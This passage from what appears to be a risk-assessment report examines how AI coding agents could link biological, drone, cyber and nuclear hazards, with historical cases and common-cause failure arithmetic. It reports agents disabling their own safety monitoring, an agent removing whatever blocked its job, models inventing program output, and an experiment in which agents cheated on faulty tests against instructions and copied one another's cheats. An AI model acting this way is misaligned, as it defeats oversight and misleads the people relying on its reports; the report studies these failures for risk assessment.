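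People have supervised agents more closely when the work involves real equipment. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and Katzenburg (2026) let an agent choose measurements in a chemistry laboratory, interpret the data and rank a set of oxidants. Its ranking matched one from conventional software, and chemists confirmed its readings and its judgement of which experiments had failed. People set the limits of the campaign beforehand, and the system required authorisation for any operation that would change the state of the laboratory.

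*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) reports tests with mixtures of dye and water, which are cheap, harmless and easy to check. In one test, the human operator had to find the root cause of a fault before anyone could correct the protocol. In another, the agent found several problems in a naive protocol and traced their causes on its own, while the operator decided which limitations to accept and which to address.

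An agent's knowledge of a subject is a poor guide to how well it will do laboratory work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, describes an experiment with atomic-force microscopes, which map surfaces by touch. Models that answered questions about the field well did not reliably operate the microscopes well. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) describes a benchmark based on experts' protocols and real experiments, and concludes that existing agents fall short of the requirements of autonomous laboratory work.

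If agents do close that gap, automated laboratories would remove much of the need for manual skill, which was one of the obstacles for novices in the Active Site trial. They would also introduce an obstacle that someone working alone at a private bench doesn't face, because the laboratory's owner can ask who a customer is and what an experiment is for, and can stop the machines.

### Drone software

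Drone software has several layers, the lowest of which keeps the aircraft level, while the highest may recognise objects or plan a route around them. The control station sits between them, showing the drone on a map and passing on commands such as take off, fly to this point and land. Burke (2025), in *Robot builds a robot's brain*, had AI models write all the code for a complete control station for a small civilian drone. The program came to about 10,000 lines and took about 100 hours of human time. In some stages, more than half of that time was spent waiting for the models. Burke estimates that an earlier, very similar program took about 2,000 hours.

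The twentyfold saving is a rough figure. Students had written most of the earlier program, and Burke worked out their hours from their course credits. The students' version also had a login system and a database intended for groups of drones. Burke had also worked on the earlier program, so the person instructing the AI models already knew what the program should do.

The drone took off, flew to a chosen point and returned, over an empty field and with a manual control available. In earlier flights it had once failed to take off on command and once failed to show its position. Burke thought mid-2025 models could manage about 10,000 lines of code at most, whereas a widely used program for the lowest layer has about a million. Agents can now complete tasks many times longer than they could then, so that limit has very probably risen. Burke leaves open how to test AI-written code well enough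 for drones running it to fly over people.

In war, it matters how quickly a side can change its software. Drone makers in Ukraine say that when the enemy finds a new way to jam their drones, they respond within weeks or a few months. AI can shorten only part of that cycle. Suppose an update takes six weeks, two of them for programming. Making the programming 20 times faster would still leave just over four weeks, because engineers have to work out what the enemy has changed, test the fix and get it onto drones at the front. There is no good public measurement of how much time AI has saved in a real military cycle.

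Still, speed matters more in war than in biology. King points out that opponents in war try to deceive each other, whereas nature does not try to deceive a scientist. Drone software that works today may fail next week because an opponent has studied it, while a protein that binds to its target will keep binding to it. An army therefore gains more from being able to replace its software quickly than from any one good program.

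### Four questions for a proposed link

It is easy to imagine links between technologies, and most of them sound plausible in a sentence. An assessor can sort them with four questions:

- Which bottleneck does the link remove?
- Does another bottleneck remain?
- Is there a simpler route to the same harm?
- Has anyone observed the link?

The first three answers indicate how much a link could add to the risk, and the fourth indicates how much to trust that estimate.

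| Proposed link | Bottleneck removed | Bottleneck that remains | Simpler route | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent runs protein-design software | Skill with specialist programs | Judging the designs; making and testing them | Yes, for any harm that needs no new molecule | In research and safety tests |
| An agent runs an automated laboratory | Some manual skill | Access to the laboratory and materials; faults that need a person | For trained people, an ordinary laboratory | In supervised research |
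| An agent writes drone software | Programming time | Recognising targets; testing; production | For simple flights, existing software and a pilot | In a civilian demonstration |

A coding agent removes a bottleneck only if it works when somebody needs it. The Federation of American Scientists uses the term "capability–reliability gap" for systems that can do a task but not consistently enough to be useful. An agent that succeeds once in thirty attempts could help a researcher who has time to retry but be useless to a pilot who has a minute to act.

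The answers also depend on who is using the link. An AI-written control station adds almost nothing for a small group that wants to fly a drone, because anyone can already install a good control program. An army gains more, since it has to change its software whenever the enemy changes its jamming. So an assessor should specify the user before answering the questions, or the assessment may combine an amateur's motives with an army's resources.

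On the fourth question, a lack of cases is good evidence against a link if thousands of people have had the means and motive to use it for years, but it shows very little if the link became possible only recently or if its users would hide it. The links in biology are new, and nobody who misused them would publish the results. Armies have been able to use AI-written code for longer, but they keep quiet about it too.

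### The sceptical case

No attack on public record has combined AI-designed biology, an autonomous weapon and a coding agent. Sceptics can also argue that such an attack is unlikely.

Attackers usually choose simple means. Explosives and firearms account for most attacks in the University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database, which goes back to 1970. These weapons are familiar and usually work. Unusual methods require practice and unusual purchases, both of which attract attention, so even a group that could build something elaborate has reason to use a gun instead.

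Combining technologies also adds points of failure. If a plan needs three parts and each works four times out of five, the whole plan works only about half of the time. The parts also have to fit together, and they may need people with different training who don't share a vocabulary. A company can solve such problems with meetings, outside consultants and a second attempt, but a secret group has to do without most of these.

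Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, is the best-documented example. In the early 1990s it had thousands of members, including trained scientists, and hundreds of millions of dollars. It pursued biological and chemical weapons at the same time and planned to mass-produce assault rifles. As far as anyone knows, its biological programme killed nobody. Its members made more progress with chemistry, and in March 1995 they released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands. Even so, the cult's large chemical plant never reached its planned output.

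Much of the failure was organisational. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, found that the cult's strict hierarchy made it easy to start the programmes and pay for them but distorted how members developed and judged them. The leader, Shoko Asahara, valued devotion, and devoted subordinates are slow to report that an expensive project isn't working. Secrecy kept out other people who might have pointed out the failures, and more money wouldn't have solved either problem.

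Aum kept trying after years of failure and eventually killed people with the simpler of its two programmes, so such groups are not harmless. But its history suggests that ambition, money and scientists are not enough, and most violent groups have less of all three. *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (Ruberry, 2026) reports analysts' view that the global jihadi movement has fractured and can no longer mount operations as sophisticated as the attacks of 11 September 2001. It also warns that advanced technologies now pose terrorist threats just as dangerous.

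### What agents do to the cost of combining

The sceptical argument is most convincing for attacks that need all three technologies, and less so for the links in the table, where an agent helps with only one other hazard. An attacker who prefers simple methods might well use an agent if it makes a task easier. Criminals already use agents for theft and extortion.

Coding agents make it easier to combine capabilities because much of the difficulty is the tedious work of making one system's output usable by another. Someone who once needed a biologist, a programmer and a person who could talk to both might now need only one of them. That would especially help a secret group, since any recruit might go to the police.

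Agents can also repeat an attempt inside a computer many times at little cost. At a success rate of 3%, a hundred independent attempts would include at least one success about 95% of the time. But attempts by the same model are rarely independent. A model that misunderstands the biology will tend to misunderstand it every time, and a novice with a hundred answers can't tell which is right. It is immediately clear whether a break-in to a computer has worked, but somebody has to make and test a protein, which takes the money and skill that the agent was supposed to save. Agents therefore make combinations much easier where results are easy to check, and only somewhat easier elsewhere.

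A coding agent could have supplied some of the expertise that Aum lacked, but it would not have stopped the cult from believing its own progress reports. In Cai and colleagues' test, many of the models sometimes invented a program's output instead of running it. Colleagues and reviewers may catch such an error in a university laboratory, but a closed group whose leader expects good news would have difficulty catching it.

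The published work on agents fits the Federation of American Scientists' lesson that AI changes existing risks, at least where speed is concerned. Protein design, laboratory robots and drone control all existed before coding agents, which have mainly made them quicker or easier to use. Assessors can therefore reasonably start with the known routes to harm, but the harm could grow a great deal if many more people can use those routes.

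### Warnings from intelligence agencies

On 5 December 2026, Blaise Metreweli, head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, told the Doha Forum that the agency was tracking "emerging, potentially catastrophic risks" from AI. According to the Associated Press's *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026), Metreweli was thinking of rogue actors who might use AI to develop chemical, biological or autonomous weapons, or to attack critical infrastructure and the cryptography that protects the global economy.

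The Associated Press mentions no case of anyone using AI to develop such a weapon. The only concrete incident it describes is a cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham had revealed was "AI-enabled". Some services were still offline a week later. Metreweli also lists the weapons as separate possibilities, so a reader could accept the whole list and still doubt that anyone will combine them.

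Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, had given a similar warning in October. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) lists AI alongside hostile states. The opinion article *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat* (Adler, 2026) quotes McCallum describing terrorists as "seeking to exploit AI", both to scout targets and to attack them, and notes that he also mentioned drones that use AI. The word "seeking" describes an intention, which is evidence that the threat exists but gives little indication of whether terrorists can carry it out.

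Intelligence agencies' judgements deserve to be taken seriously because they draw on secret reports, but this secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking them. The agencies also have an incentive to warn early, since the public forgives a false alarm more easily than a missed attack. An assessor can reasonably treat their warnings as informed opinion that makes the links somewhat more credible, but not as observed cases. Several warnings from British agencies may rest on the same secret reports, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation of one another.

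In May 2026 Anne Keast-Butler, the director of Britain's communications intelligence agency GCHQ, called AI "an unstoppable force" that people are turning into a weapon in ways that fall just short of war, according to SecurityWeek's *UK Cyberspying Chief Calls AI 'an Unstoppable Force' and Warns About Russia*. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, expects that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology across critical national infrastructure.

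## How a failure in one domain weakens protection in another

A cyberattack can stop a hospital from treating a disease, even though it doesn't help anyone make one. Hazards can interact in this way even if no attacker combines them, so the failures of Aum Shinrikyo offer little reassurance here. One event only has to damage a defence needed against another. It may remove a safeguard, use up the capacity to respond, or mislead a government about who is to blame.

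The best-documented cases are cyberattacks in which AI played no reported part, so an assessor has to work out which features of each case would still hold if AI were involved.

### Lost safeguards

In June 2017, attackers hid a destructive program called NotPetya in an update to M.E.Doc, accounting software that many companies in Ukraine used for their taxes. NotPetya was a worm, a program that copies itself between computers without human direction. It spread through the connections between multinational companies' Ukrainian offices and their global networks. It could also steal passwords from one machine and use them to enter others, so a single unpatched computer could endanger a network of patched ones. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate that the damage totaled more than $10 billion.

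The attack on Ukraine also damaged defences against other hazards. Automatic radiation monitoring stopped at the Chernobyl nuclear site, and staff had to take readings with hand-held meters. The attack halted production for a time at the American drug company Merck. This was one reason Merck borrowed doses of its vaccine against HPV, a virus that can cause cervical cancer, from a US government stockpile. Neither lapse is known to have hurt anyone. Hand-held meters and stored vaccine were still available because they don't depend on an office network.

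The way NotPetya got in would work just as well with AI. M.E.Doc's customers had given a supplier standing permission to change the software on their computers, and customers of a coding agent often give the same permission. But NotPetya did the same few things everywhere, whereas an agent that finds one way blocked can try another. Many agents depend on a model in a company's data centre, and the company can cut them off, but nobody can do that to an agent running on a downloaded open-weight model.

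NotPetya was also obvious within hours because computers stopped working, whereas the DNA supplier's lapse in the maintenance accident could go unnoticed for months. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

It is hard to say how far such an agent could go before people regained control. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), which summarises a July 2025 roundtable of about fifty experts, cites the Morris worm as a precedent. A graduate student released the worm in 1988, and it copied itself so often that it overwhelmed thousands of computers. The experts thought that even an agent that could work alone only briefly might speed up an attack and make it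 harder to control or trace. They judged that attackers had so far used AI only to improve familiar methods, but they met before Anthropic reported the extortion and espionage campaigns of 2025.

### Overloaded response

Six weeks before NotPetya, a worm called WannaCry locked files and demanded payment to release them. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. It did not specifically target the National Health Service (NHS), but the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts in England, which run hospitals and other services.

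WannaCry locked staff out of devices at 34 of those trusts. The other 46 reported disruption but were not locked out. Trusts in this group had switched off email and other systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them early enough, and their staff went back to pen and paper.

Those precautions then hampered the response. Many trusts could not email the national health bodies, because either the worm or their own precautions had taken email down. Staff shared information on personal phones instead, often through WhatsApp, and told the auditors that this had worked well. The Department of Health had a plan for a cyberattack but had never tested it locally, so at first nobody was sure who should lead. Trusts reported the attack to several bodies, including the local police.

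NHS England counted 6,912 appointments cancelled because of the WannaCry attack and estimated that the full number exceeded 19,000. Five emergency departments had to send some patients elsewhere, though nobody recorded how many. The disruption could have been much worse, but the attack came on a Friday, which gave the 595 infected GP practices a weekend to recover, and that evening a security researcher activated a kill switch that stopped the worm from locking more devices.

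A future attack may have no kill switch and may come with less warning than WannaCry did. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw two months before WannaCry, and the NHS's technology body had sent out alerts in March and April. Every infected NHS organisation was running Windows systems that were unpatched or that Microsoft no longer supported. In Epoch AI's Firefox test, by contrast, an AI model built working attacks from security fixes before users had received them. The hospitals' precautionary shutdowns could more easily happen again. A trust that suspects an AI system it relies on will probably switch it off and then have to manage without it.

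On 3 June 2024, a ransomware attack hit Synnovis, which runs laboratories for hospitals and GPs in south-east London. The hospitals could no longer match donated blood to individual patients, so they used type O, which is safe for nearly everyone. NHS England's *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack* says this contributed to a national shortage of type O blood. The attack therefore also affected hospitals that had never used Synnovis, because they drew on the same stocks.

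Recovery took months. According to NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024), the two most affected trusts had postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures by late September. Eleven of those postponements came in the sixteenth week after the attack. BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* reports that one patient died unexpectedly, and that investigators found a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors. The *Health Service Journal* counted nearly 600 incidents linked to the attack. Patient care suffered in 170 of them, with severe harm in one case, moderate harm in 14 and low harm in the rest.

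Most of the recorded incidents did not affect care, and most of those that did caused little harm. Staff and neighbouring laboratories made up for much of the disruption. But the attack came in June, outside the flu season, and the neighbouring laboratories' own systems were working. If hospitals across the country relied on one AI service and it failed, those laboratories would need help too.

Suppose a hospital system has 1,000 beds and normally uses 650. It could handle an outbreak that raises the need to 900 beds, or a software failure that puts 300 beds out of use, but if both happened at once it would be 200 beds short.

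| Situation | Beds needed | Beds available | Patients without a bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal week | 650 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Outbreak only | 900 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Software failure only | 650 | 700 | 0 |
| Both | 900 | 700 | 200 |

In a normal week, the system has 350 spare beds. The outbreak takes 250 of them and the failure takes 300, so the system can cope with either one alone. Together they take 550, which leaves the system 200 beds short. An assessor who tests each event separately and adds the results will find no harm.

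The harm also begins abruptly. During the outbreak, the system could lose 100 beds without turning anyone away, but each further bed lost would leave another patient without one. A manager who has seen several small software failures cause no harm may therefore have learned very little about what a larger one would do.

The system could avoid the shortfall by postponing 200 planned admissions, much as the London hospitals postponed procedures, although those patients would wait longer. It could also send 200 people to neighbouring hospitals, unless the same software had failed there. In real hospitals, care gets worse gradually as wards fill, and a software failure takes away test results and records rather than beds. An outbreak is much more likely to coincide with a disruption that lasts four months than with one that lasts an afternoon, although working out how likely requires a separate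 calculation.

### From a fault to a military crisis

A government that mistakes an accident for an attack may retaliate against a country that did not attack it. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite system indicated that the United States had launched nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and reported a malfunction. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches.

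The Federation of American Scientists argues that AI could make such mistakes more likely and harder to correct. An analyst who receives a warning from an opaque model may be unable to find out what prompted it. Bad data can produce odd results that look like an enemy's deception. The other side, which may also be using AI to help interpret events, may see a malfunction in its rival's systems as a deliberate signal.

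The Federation considers shorter decision time the most important way AI could destabilise a crisis. If software detects a threat in seconds, leaders come under pressure to respond almost as fast. They consult fewer people, check fewer sources and are more inclined to accept a machine's output. Each side also knows that the other can act quickly, so waiting for confirmation begins to look dangerous.

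Haste is more dangerous because cyber, conventional and nuclear forces depend on some of the same equipment. Suppose a cyberattack cuts the power to a country's airbase during a crisis. The country's leaders can't tell whether the attack is a warning or the start of an invasion, so they order a conventional strike on a rival's command centre that they believe is responsible. The command centre also controls some of the rival's nuclear weapons. The rival may conclude that the strike is an attempt to disarm it, although neither side has decided to start a nuclear war.

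Each of those decisions would be hard to reverse. Nobody can undo a missile strike, and leaders who have publicly blamed another country lose face if they withdraw the accusation. If a botched software update had caused the power cut, leaders might not find out until after they had acted.

A state that fears losing its nuclear weapons in an attack has a reason to use them first. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), based on a roundtable of more than 60 people that February, warns that AI could increase this pressure by helping an attacker find hidden weapons. One panellist argued that slow decisions can calm a crisis because diplomats and other human channels add time and restraint. That argument conflicts with the US Department of Defense's "AI-first" strategy, which treats AI adoption as a race.

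The evidence for this account comes mostly from history and expert judgement. The Federation acknowledges that there are few, if any, cases of AI supporting decisions in a nuclear crisis. Petrov's false alarm came from a system without modern AI, so such errors can happen without it, and a better system might have recognised the reflections. Participants in the roundtable also thought that AI could improve the processing of surveillance data. The effect of AI depends largely on whether an army uses the time saved by faster analysis to check the data or to act sooner.

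Governments have also responded cautiously to real cyberattacks. The United States and Britain took about eight months to publicly blame the Russian military for NotPetya, and the United States then imposed sanctions. Nobody launched a military strike, although the attack had caused billions of dollars of damage in countries that were not at war with Russia. This is good evidence that an expensive cyberattack doesn't automatically lead to war, but weaker evidence about an attack on military systems during a crisis, when leaders might feel they have to respond within hours.

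An outbreak of unclear origin could contribute to a military mistake. The Federation warns that early-warning systems may struggle to tell natural outbreaks from engineered ones, especially when data are scarce or someone has manipulated them, and that the source of a cyberattack may be unclear for some time. It doesn't explain how an outbreak might lead to a military mistake, but a hypothetical example shows one way. Soldiers at a base fall ill with an ordinary virus during a tense week, and an unrelated fault takes down the hospital's records. Together, these events might look like preparation for an attack, so the government puts its forces on alert. Its rival sees the alert but doesn't know about the illness.

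Investigators have found it hard to attribute even a known biological attack. In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. Some politicians and journalists suspected Iraq. The FBI took until 2008 to announce its conclusion that the sender was a scientist at an American army laboratory.

An outbreak develops over days or weeks, which leaves more time to investigate than a missile warning does. Doctors can take samples, laboratories can compare them, and governments can question each other. A mistaken response therefore becomes much more likely if something faster happens at the same time, such as a cyberattack or a failure of military communications.

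### The outages of November 2026

People can also see a common cause where there is none. In November 2026, several large American organisations had technical failures within a week. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) and *Rubio says 'zero' information that US outages are linked* (AP, 2026) give the causes the organisations reported.

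| Date | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft's email and workplace tools | A hidden defect in a network change that had begun in the summer |
| 13 November | The Federal Aviation Administration's network, which grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours | A router upgrade |
| 16 November | Payments at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple's App Store and other services | An internal update |
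| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled routine maintenance |

Many people refused to believe this was chance. Senator Josh Hawley said it would be "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world" if the outages were unconnected. The activist Laura Loomer called them a coordinated cyberattack without offering evidence, and urged President Trump, who was about to meet the presidents of China and Russia, to come home from Asia. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who was travelling with Trump, said there was "zero evidence" that any hostile state or criminal was involved.

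*Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the most popular theory online was that the outages were connected. More than half of the posts about JPMorgan Chase's outage linked it to others. A fabricated statement from the bank's chief executive also fuelled speculation about North Korean and Russian hackers. The monitoring firm PeakMetrics estimated that suspected bots wrote about 30% of the posts promoting conspiracy theories. That doesn't necessarily indicate a campaign, because bots write many other posts too. During an outage at the software company Workday, they wrote 34% of the conspiracy posts and 27% of the others. People apparently wrote most of the conspiracy posts, and they speculated more when explanations were slow. On the second day of the Microsoft outage, speculative posts nearly tripled.

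Downdetector, a site that tracks outages, recorded more of them that week than in any other week of the previous 12 months, according to figures Sabin cites. Over a longer period, however, such numbers had clear precedents. Publicity may also have made the cluster look larger, because a fault at a bank was more newsworthy after Microsoft's failure and the grounding of flights than it would have been a month earlier.

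Nobody has publicly identified a common cause, such as a faulty update or an intruder that affected all of the organisations. Most of the stated causes are similar, since several organisations were changing their own systems when something went wrong. However, such changes are among the most common causes of outages in any week.

Grantham-Philips and colleagues also report a real cyberattack that November on an unclassified CIA system that handles publicly available information. An assessor who dismissed all that month's incidents as a coincidence of harmless faults would have been wrong about this one.

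The only reported link between AI and the outages was indirect. In October, AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world, and organisations hurried to install fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including the NSA's, had failed to restart after this patching. The NSA mentioned only routine maintenance. Both accounts may be true, because maintenance normally includes security updates, but the agency has not publicly confirmed Clayton's.

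AP reports that Clayton also blamed security upgrades for the outages more generally, but the other organisations' explanations give this less support. Microsoft had begun its network change in the summer, before the PHP warning, and said that neither AI nor agents had caused its outage. The Federal Aviation Administration blamed a router, and JPMorgan Chase blamed a bug. On this evidence, hurried patching may explain one of the five outages in the table.

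When AI finds a flaw in software that thousands of organisations use, they all have to update their systems at about the same time, and a hurried, faulty repair could cause failures in many places at once. Something similar happened in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals, although that case did not involve a flaw found by AI.

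Delaying a security update is also risky, as hospitals that had not patched their computers found in 2017. Google reported in November 2026 that attackers were using language models to study security patches and identify the flaws they repaired, so publishing a patch can also help attackers. An organisation can limit the damage from a bad update by trying it on a few machines first, but its other machines remain open to attack until the trial ends.

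## How to estimate the combined risk

Some links between hazards that pass the four questions about bottlenecks, simpler routes and evidence will add almost nothing to the total risk, while one or two may add a great deal. To tell them apart, an assessor has to estimate how often the hazards occur together and how much worse that is than having them occur separately. The arithmetic is easy, but most of the inputs are guesses, so the result is more useful for comparing assumptions than for making predictions.

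### Why multiplying the factors misleads

The Federation of American Scientists treats risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence as a heuristic, but American agencies have also used the formula to calculate priorities. *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) examined its use in protecting infrastructure against terrorists and found that the formula ignores correlations among its factors, that the risks it produces don't add up to a correct total, and that its inputs are subjective and ambiguous.

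Multiplying averages can give a very wrong estimate when the events are correlated, even if every average is correct. In an invented example, one order in 1,000 is dangerous at each of two DNA suppliers, and screening is down on 10% of days at supplier A and 5% of days at supplier B. Multiplying these rates gives one missed dangerous order per 10,000 orders at A and one per 20,000 at B, so A looks twice as risky. But if the people who send dangerous orders to B can tell when its screening is down and wait for those days, all their orders get through. B then misses one dangerous order per 1,000 orders, which makes it ten times as risky as A.

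In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), a reply to a critic, Gerald Brown and Cox argue that omitted correlations can reverse the formula's rankings in this way, and that nobody has shown the formula to produce better results than chance. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepts the three factors as a way to break a risk into parts, but calls their product "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism.

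The Council found that the same approach works well for floods, where engineers have long records. Even there, the factors can affect one another. A better levee makes a town less vulnerable, so more people build behind it, and a flood that does get through destroys more houses. The Council thought analysts could in principle allow for dependence between the factors and still multiply them, but that such feedback was too complicated to capture with simple multiplication.

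Attackers also make the risk harder to estimate because they can learn things the defender doesn't know. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes a hypothetical attacker who must choose between plan A, with a 30% chance of success, and plan B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the deaths from each to 200,000.

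On these odds, an attacker who can't tell in advance whether B would work should choose B, so the defender seems right to concentrate on B. An attacker who can tell will switch to A in the 40% of cases where B wouldn't work. Splitting the defence then saves 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for concentrating on B. Brown and Cox recommend choosing a defence that limits the worst expected loss across all probabilities consistent with what the defender knows.

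This objection applies to attackers who study defences and adapt to them. A faulty coding agent doesn't change its behaviour in response to a published risk assessment, so ordinary probability is still a reasonable way to estimate the risk of accidents, as long as the estimate allows for dependence between them.

### Conditional probability and common causes

A conditional probability is the chance of one event given that another has happened. Suppose the lights are out in any one house on 1% of evenings. If the houses had nothing in common, two neighbours would both be in the dark on 0.01% of evenings. But most failures affect the whole street, so if one house is dark, the chance that the house next door is dark too may be 90%. Both are then dark on 0.9% of evenings, which is 90 times as often. In general:

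P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The last term is the hard one to find. Reliability engineers often estimate it with the beta-factor model, which K.N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of teaching slides, describe it as perhaps the most common approach across industries. It divides each component's failures into those that happen to it alone and those that come from a cause it shares with the others. Beta (β) is the shared fraction. For two components that each fail with a small probability p:

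P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

The first term is the chance that the common cause strikes, and the second is the chance that both components fail separately by coincidence.

Engineers estimate beta from operating records if they have them, and otherwise from a checklist or their own judgement. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, has 37 questions and gives values between 0.5% and 10%, depending on the equipment. An older one, from 1987, gives values from about 0.1% to 30%. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the standard's scores seem arbitrary and that nobody has explained them. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, adapt the method to software in control systems and note that most models of common-cause failure rely on operational data. No such data are public for coding agents working in unrelated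 companies, so any beta for them is a guess.

The engineers' method of looking for common causes is useful even without a value for beta. They distinguish the root cause, which is the basic fault, from the coupling factor, which exposes several components to that fault. Typical coupling factors are shared software, maintenance staff and procedures. In the maintenance accident, the root cause was the agent's tendency to remove whatever blocked a job, and the coupling factor was that both firms used the agent. An assessor can list coupling factors by asking each organisation what it runs and who maintains it.

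### A worked example

Suppose a DNA supplier and a drone contractor each have a 1% chance of a serious lapse in any given year. If the lapses are independent, the chance of both happening in the same year is 1% × 1%, or 0.01%.

Now suppose that a tenth of each hazard's probability comes from a common cause, such as a fault in an agent that both firms use. The common cause has a 0.1% chance of occurring, and each hazard has a 0.9% chance of occurring independently. The chance of both hazards is 0.1% + (0.9% × 0.9%), or about 0.108%, which is about eleven times the 0.01% chance if they were fully independent. To compare losses, suppose that either hazard alone causes a loss of 100 units and both together cause a loss of 500.

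| | Independent | A tenth from a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of both in a year | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| Chance of at least one | 1.99% | 1.89% |
| Chance of the second, given the first | 1% | 10.8% |
| Expected loss per year | 2.03 | 2.32 |

Each hazard still has a 1% chance overall, so if more of the lapses occur in the same years, fewer years have any lapse. The chance of at least one lapse therefore falls, and someone who counts only the years with a lapse could conclude that the common cause has made things slightly safer.

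Dependence raises the expected loss, the average over many years, by less than 15%. It has a much larger effect on the worst outcome, which happens about once in 925 years instead of once in 10,000. That change may matter little to a company that can absorb an average loss, but it should matter a great deal to a government that has to keep hospitals open in the worst year.

How much the average changes depends on the joint loss. If two lapses together cost exactly as much as two lapses in different years, dependence makes no difference to it:

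| Loss if both occur | Expected loss, independent | Expected loss, common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.99 | 1.89 |
| 200 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 500 | 2.03 | 2.32 |
| 1,000 | 2.08 | 2.86 |
| 10,000 | 2.98 | 12.59 |

The combined loss from two events can far exceed the sum of their separate losses when the first event uses up the capacity to deal with the second. For example, an outbreak and a software failure can together leave hospitals short of beds. The combined loss is smaller than the sum if the second event mostly damages what the first has already destroyed.

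The result is also sensitive to beta. A beta of 1% doubles the chance of both lapses, and a beta of 30% makes it about 30 times higher. Nobody knows the joint loss or the right beta for coding agents, so an assessor should publish a table like this one with the assumptions beside it. A single figure such as 2.32 looks far more certain than it is. The National Research Council notes that even mature assessments of natural and industrial hazards are often uncertain by a factor of 3 to 10 or more.

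The model also exaggerates the combined risk because it assumes that the common cause always disables everything exposed to it. With three hazards of 1% each, the chance of all three in a year is one in a million if they are independent. With a beta of 10%, the model gives about one in 1,000. That estimate is believable for three freezers on one circuit, but not for several thousand companies that use the same agent for different jobs. More elaborate models allow for partial failures but require guessing more numbers.

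### Evidence that AI agents fail together

Experiments have begun to show how much agents' failures can depend on one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, each with its design and predictions fixed in advance, covering 20,111 agents from six commercial models. The agents received programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass, and their instructions forbade them to tamper with the tests or write code to fit them. An agent could honestly submit correct code and fail, report the fault, or cheat to pass, for example with code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

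When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted by the system also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An assessor who tested one agent alone and assumed independence would estimate the chance of two agents both cheating at about 0.5% (7% × 7%). If the second agent sees the first one's accepted cheat, the chance is closer to 6.6% (7% × 94%).

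Agents on the same team may be inclined to cheat on the same problems, so some of that gap could come from the problem and not from copying. Planting a cheat in the record gives a cleaner comparison. When Vaid added one accepted cheat to a record that had none, cheating rose from 44% to 96% in the model used in most of the experiments, from 9% to 86% in a second model and from 17% to 58% in a third.

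The high starting point of 44% probably reflects a sentence in the instructions telling agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty team record and instructions without the sentence. The experiments therefore show both a common cause, the shared sentence, and a cascade, the copying that followed.

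Catching cheats gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) who then saw one went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first of two problems, the share of cheats grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings.

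These figures can't serve as a beta for the real world, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and 16,129 of the agents came from one model. Dependence also ranged from nearly total to none, depending on the model and the problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem in the network experiment.

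Copying also requires agents to see one another's work. The hypothetical DNA supplier and drone contractor use the same agent but share no record, so cheating could not spread from one to the other by copying. The shared sentence could more easily affect both, because a software firm may well give the same instructions to all its customers' agents.

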